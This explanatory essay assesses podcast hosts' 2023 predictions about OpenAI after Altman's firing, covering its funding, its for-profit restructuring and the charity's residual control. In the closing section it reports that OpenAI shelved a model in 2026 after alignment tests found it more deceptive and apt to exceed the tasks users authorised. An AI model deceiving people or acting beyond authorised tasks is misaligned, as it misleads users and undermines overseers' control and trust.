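The hosts chose their winners and losers the day before OpenAI announced Altman's return, knowing he might go back. One host said Microsoft's announcement that it was hiring Altman was only "a holding statement", meant to calm shareholders before the markets opened, and doubted that he wanted to be a Microsoft employee. Altman never took the job, and Nadella later testified that hiring OpenAI's staff had been a contingency plan.

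Patel called Altman a "huge, huge loser". He said losing a company you founded is awful, and compared Altman to Steve Jobs, who spent 12 years away from Apple. Altman returned after four days and regained his board seat in March 2024. In May 2026 he was still running the company, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported was worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Heath had rated Altman more of a winner, but his reason was that he expected Microsoft to give Altman all the computing power he needed. Patel was right, though, to predict that the weekend would leave Altman unable to trust people he had relied on, and Altman still described it as "very painful" in court. Witnesses there also repeated accusations of dishonesty left over from the affair.

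Several other predictions, including the one that ChatGPT was finished, failed because OpenAI did not collapse. One host thought OpenAI might return to research and make ChatGPT a lower priority. Instead, OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit company in October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* noted. According to Mowshowitz, most of OpenAI's strongest alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, had left by early 2025.

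The hosts also thought the crisis had vindicated Google, which critics had mocked for releasing AI products too slowly. Google did recover, and the hosts were right about one of the reasons, which was that it could put AI search in front of more people than anyone else. But when Pierce later explained Google's lead, he did not give caution as a reason. The hosts were less sure about Anthropic, though they thought it might pick up some of OpenAI's staff. By April 2026, Patel was saying that researchers leaving OpenAI were mostly going to Anthropic.

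The worst forecast, and one of the most confident, came from a host who said it was "pretty safe to say" that the era of moving fast and breaking things in generative AI had ended, because Microsoft would take over the work and proceed carefully. Pierce predicted the opposite in his anniversary essay ten days later. Farrow told Patel in 2026 that many people inside the AI companies feared a race to the bottom on safety, and that their concern had grown during the year and a half he spent reporting.

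## Can a safety mission survive commercial success? The hosts' arguments

The hosts did not need to know why the directors had fired Altman to see a problem with a charity running one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world. Their argument runs through both the emergency episode and Pierce's anniversary essay, and it has four steps:

1. Advanced AI costs more than donors will give.
2. Investors will pay for it, but they want products and returns.
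3. Once an organisation has taken the money, it finds it very hard to do without.
4. When profit and the public good conflict, profit usually wins.

Either Pierce or Heath made the claim about needing the money, since the speaker was a host talking to Patel. Pierce claims in his essay that profit wins.

### From donors to investors

In The Verge's recording, the hosts said that Elon Musk gave OpenAI its first donation and stopped giving when he left. OpenAI then turned to Microsoft, which one host said had paid mostly in credits for its own cloud service.

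The sums are much larger now. In spring 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round, according to The Verge's *The vibes are off at OpenAI*. The hosts mentioned the private messaging app Signal as another organisation with a charity in charge. In November 2023 Signal expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025, which gives an idea of how far donations can go.

So donors could not have paid for OpenAI's plan to train the largest models itself. A charity that only studied other companies' models would not have needed Microsoft. The rest of the argument therefore depends on the founders' decision that the way to make AGI safe was to build it.

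Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, once interviewed Altman for a book about venture capital. She told Heath in The Verge's *The quest to keep OpenAI honest* (2025) that Altman had explicitly wanted a nonprofit to protect the technology from investors. He was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and knew what investors would ask for. Bracy was campaigning against OpenAI's plans at the time of her comments, but her account fits the limits that OpenAI later put on investors' returns.

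Even with those limits, Microsoft had a reason to want more products. One host pointed out that every ChatGPT query ran on Microsoft's servers, so the company gained from growth in other ways too. Another host imagined Nadella watching DevDay and saying "hell yeah", while at least one person inside OpenAI said "hell no".

### Mozilla, and needing the money

One host said that once an organisation decides it wants the money, "it becomes very hard to not want the money anymore". The host's example was Mozilla, a charity that owns the company behind the Firefox web browser. The company gets most of its income from Google. The host said this "feels really bad" to a charity that wants to make the internet better, but Mozilla could not do its work without the money. The host thought such an organisation needs a leader so devoted to the mission that nothing will change them, because otherwise it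 starts chasing the money "and then that's what you become".

Mozilla is a good example of dependence, but it does not really support that last step. It has relied on Google's money for years and still makes a browser that competes with Google's. Google pays it for search traffic, and the deal works even if Mozilla stays fairly small, but OpenAI's investors need OpenAI to become enormous. Pierce recognised this in December 2025, when he said a fairly successful ChatGPT would count as a failure.

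### Do shareholders win?

In the anniversary essay, which AIPressRoom reposted, Pierce revisited OpenAI's original mission statement, in which the founders promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". He found this vague but good, and said it is easy to say when there is no financial return but much harder when analysts think the market is worth more than a trillion dollars.

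Pierce then raised the same question about Google, asking whether Pichai, who had spent five years calling AI more profound than electricity or fire, owed AI's value to shareholders or to humanity. He saw little evidence that anyone could serve both, and said that "historically speaking, shareholders tend to win".

He gave no historical evidence for this. Google is an easy case because it is an ordinary company with shareholders to satisfy, while OpenAI's founders had tried to design an exception.

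Pierce then asked whether the AI we need is also the AI that makes the most money. People seem to like getting help with business emails, spreadsheets and code, but he was less sure that they wanted AI-generated news stories written for search engines, or chatbots as companions. Companies can make money from all of these, so sales alone do not show which ones we need.

OpenAI later gave him a clear example of the conflict when it made ChatGPT less flattering and people used it less. But flattery is an everyday harm, and the essay contains little about whether a company would give up a profitable model that its own staff thought was seriously dangerous, the case that most worried OpenAI's founders.

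### Was it the structure or the board?

Another host, apparently Patel, thought people were exaggerating how strange OpenAI was. He said its complicated chart came down to "three boxes" and that this structure was common outside Silicon Valley, citing Bosch, the German engineering firm, and European companies owned by towns.

Silicon Valley's usual arrangement does not make leaders very accountable either. Founders often hold shares with extra votes, and this host said Meta's shareholders try to remove Mark Zuckerberg every year but he outvotes them. The host thought OpenAI's "fundamental mistake" was having a small, inexperienced board with nobody to check it, "not the structure itself". He also thought the board should have given a warning first.

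Bosch is a weaker example than it sounds because, although its charitable foundation owns about 94% of the company, a separate trust holds nearly all the votes. The foundation mostly spends its dividends on causes such as health and education. Bosch shows that a charity can own a successful business for decades, but not that it can order the business to stop selling something, as OpenAI's board was supposed to be able to do.

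His criticism of the directors is stronger. Farrow told Patel in The Verge's 2026 interview that even Nadella could not get anyone to explain the firing. Nadella called Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, who asked around but could not find out either. People looked for the usual reasons for such a sudden dismissal, such as embezzlement or a sex crime. Farrow said some of the old directors now admit they had bad legal advice. If they had explained themselves to Microsoft and the staff, they might have kept some support.

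But the board's conduct is hard to separate from OpenAI's structure. The founders wanted directors who could act against investors' wishes, and a check strong enough to stop a hasty firing could also have stopped a justified one. If Microsoft had held that power, an investor could have vetoed the charity's decisions.

Heath remembered a phone call that weekend in which an executive told the directors they were killing the company. One director replied that this would be perfectly in line with the board's mission. Employees were aghast. A more experienced board would probably have put it more tactfully, but the disagreement was real. The directors' duty could require them to let the business fail, while hundreds of people had come to OpenAI to make it succeed.

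### What the board's defeat proves

In November 2023, the directors gave in because almost all the staff were threatening to leave and Microsoft had promised every one of them a job. No vote or court ruling forced them to. The board could have kept its legal control and ended up with hardly anyone to run the company.

Pierce's line about shareholders therefore needs some adjusting. OpenAI's investors had no vote but got what they wanted, in large part because employees pushed for it. Some of those employees also had stakes in the company, though that does not prove they signed the letter for the money.

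It is less clear that money beat safety. The directors' main complaint was that they could not trust Altman, and they never asked anyone to choose between a profitable product and a safe one. Farrow thought that "capitalist incentives won out", but also that the people who fought for Altman often had incomplete information. We cannot know from one badly explained firing whether a well-prepared board would also have lost. Pierce wrote that the drama was "ultimately maybe not related to the broader question".

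The crisis proves only that the right to fire a chief executive is worth little if the directors cannot keep the staff and the main investor afterwards.

### What control the charity kept

Altman's firing and return also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company completed the restructuring in October 2025, which allowed it to issue ordinary shares and potentially give shareholders more of a voice. Fortune (2025) reported that both were widely seen as critical to raising the billions it still needed.

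OpenAI's restructuring is what the hosts' argument predicts. The company removed its caps on profits and says that all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in value. The charity also lost some of its power over AGI. In 2023, its board alone could decide when OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft now has access to the technology until 2032, including models that an independent panel has verified as AGI.

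On paper, the charity kept considerable power. It can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a product's release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI also accepted that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters.

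Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, called that rule and the committee's power "silver linings". Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, which quoted Hedley, also noted that the charity must give the attorneys general of California and Delaware 21 days' notice of any restriction on its governance rights, and that they can go to court if a dispute arises. The directors had no such agreement in 2023.

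The charity may not use these powers much. Most of its directors can also sit on the company's board. The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require only two of them, including the chair of the safety committee, to stay off it, and give OpenAI a year to arrange that. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the charity's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

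November 2023 is arguably a counterexample, but a discouraging one, since nearly all the directors who tried it lost their seats. In The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, from August 2026, the reporter Hayden Field told Patel that Altman had "already cleaned out the board" and had supporters around him. Farrow also reported that one director apparently wanted to vote against the conversion to a for-profit, but was recorded as abstaining after a lawyer warned of too much scrutiny. OpenAI disputes this.

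The charity also has a much larger financial interest than before. Its stake was worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), and it will get more shares if the company's valuation reaches a certain level. That gives the charity a lot to spend on good causes, but it also gives its directors a strong reason to want the company to grow. If the hosts were right about how hard it is to stop wanting money, that should worry anyone relying on the directors to say no.

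### Does AI need a different kind of leader?

If directors are unlikely to overrule the chief executive, a lot depends on who that is. Pierce and Patel discussed this in April 2026, in the episode *Fear and loathing at OpenAI*, after The New Yorker published its investigation of Altman. According to The Vergecast's introduction, they talked about all the ways he is "just an exceedingly normal businessman". They also considered why AI might or might not demand another kind of leader, and concluded that a person's answer almost certainly depends on how important they expect AI to be.

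Founders of technology companies often exaggerate and tell different people what they want to hear. Customers and investors can deal with that as usual if AI is another consumer technology. But if AI could cause a catastrophe, a leader who can't be trusted about safety checks is dangerous, even if he is no worse than other founders. Pierce's doubts about AGI in 2023 made it easier to accept a leader who behaved like a normal businessman, and AI's progress since then has made it harder.

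But some criticism of Altman doesn't depend on high expectations of AI. Farrow said that some of his sources set the safety stakes aside and thought the behaviour they described would be untenable for an executive at any major company, because it caused too much dysfunction.

Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treated the remark as his explanation of why so many safety researchers had left. But replacing him might not change much. Farrow argued that AI companies have every incentive to go fast, whoever leads them, and that the pressure to be careful has to come from outside. His suggestions included mandatory safety tests before release and legal protection for employees who report problems.

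### The shelved model and the resignation

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI did put off an important product, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the model's October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

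OpenAI held back a flagship model even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to catch up with Anthropic, which counts against the idea that shareholders always win. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

But the delay was not very expensive, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the middle of that month. Businesses also do not want to buy an agent that deceives them and ignores its instructions, so safety and profit mostly aligned here. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but the charity's safety committee thought too dangerous to sell. Jain referred to the company's own standards, so the decision suggests that managers were being careful, but it does not show that the charity could have stopped them if they had not been.

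David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson is one person judging a large company, but his job gave him a better view of its safety work than any of the podcast's hosts had. He could be right about the culture even though OpenAI was right to hold back Astra.
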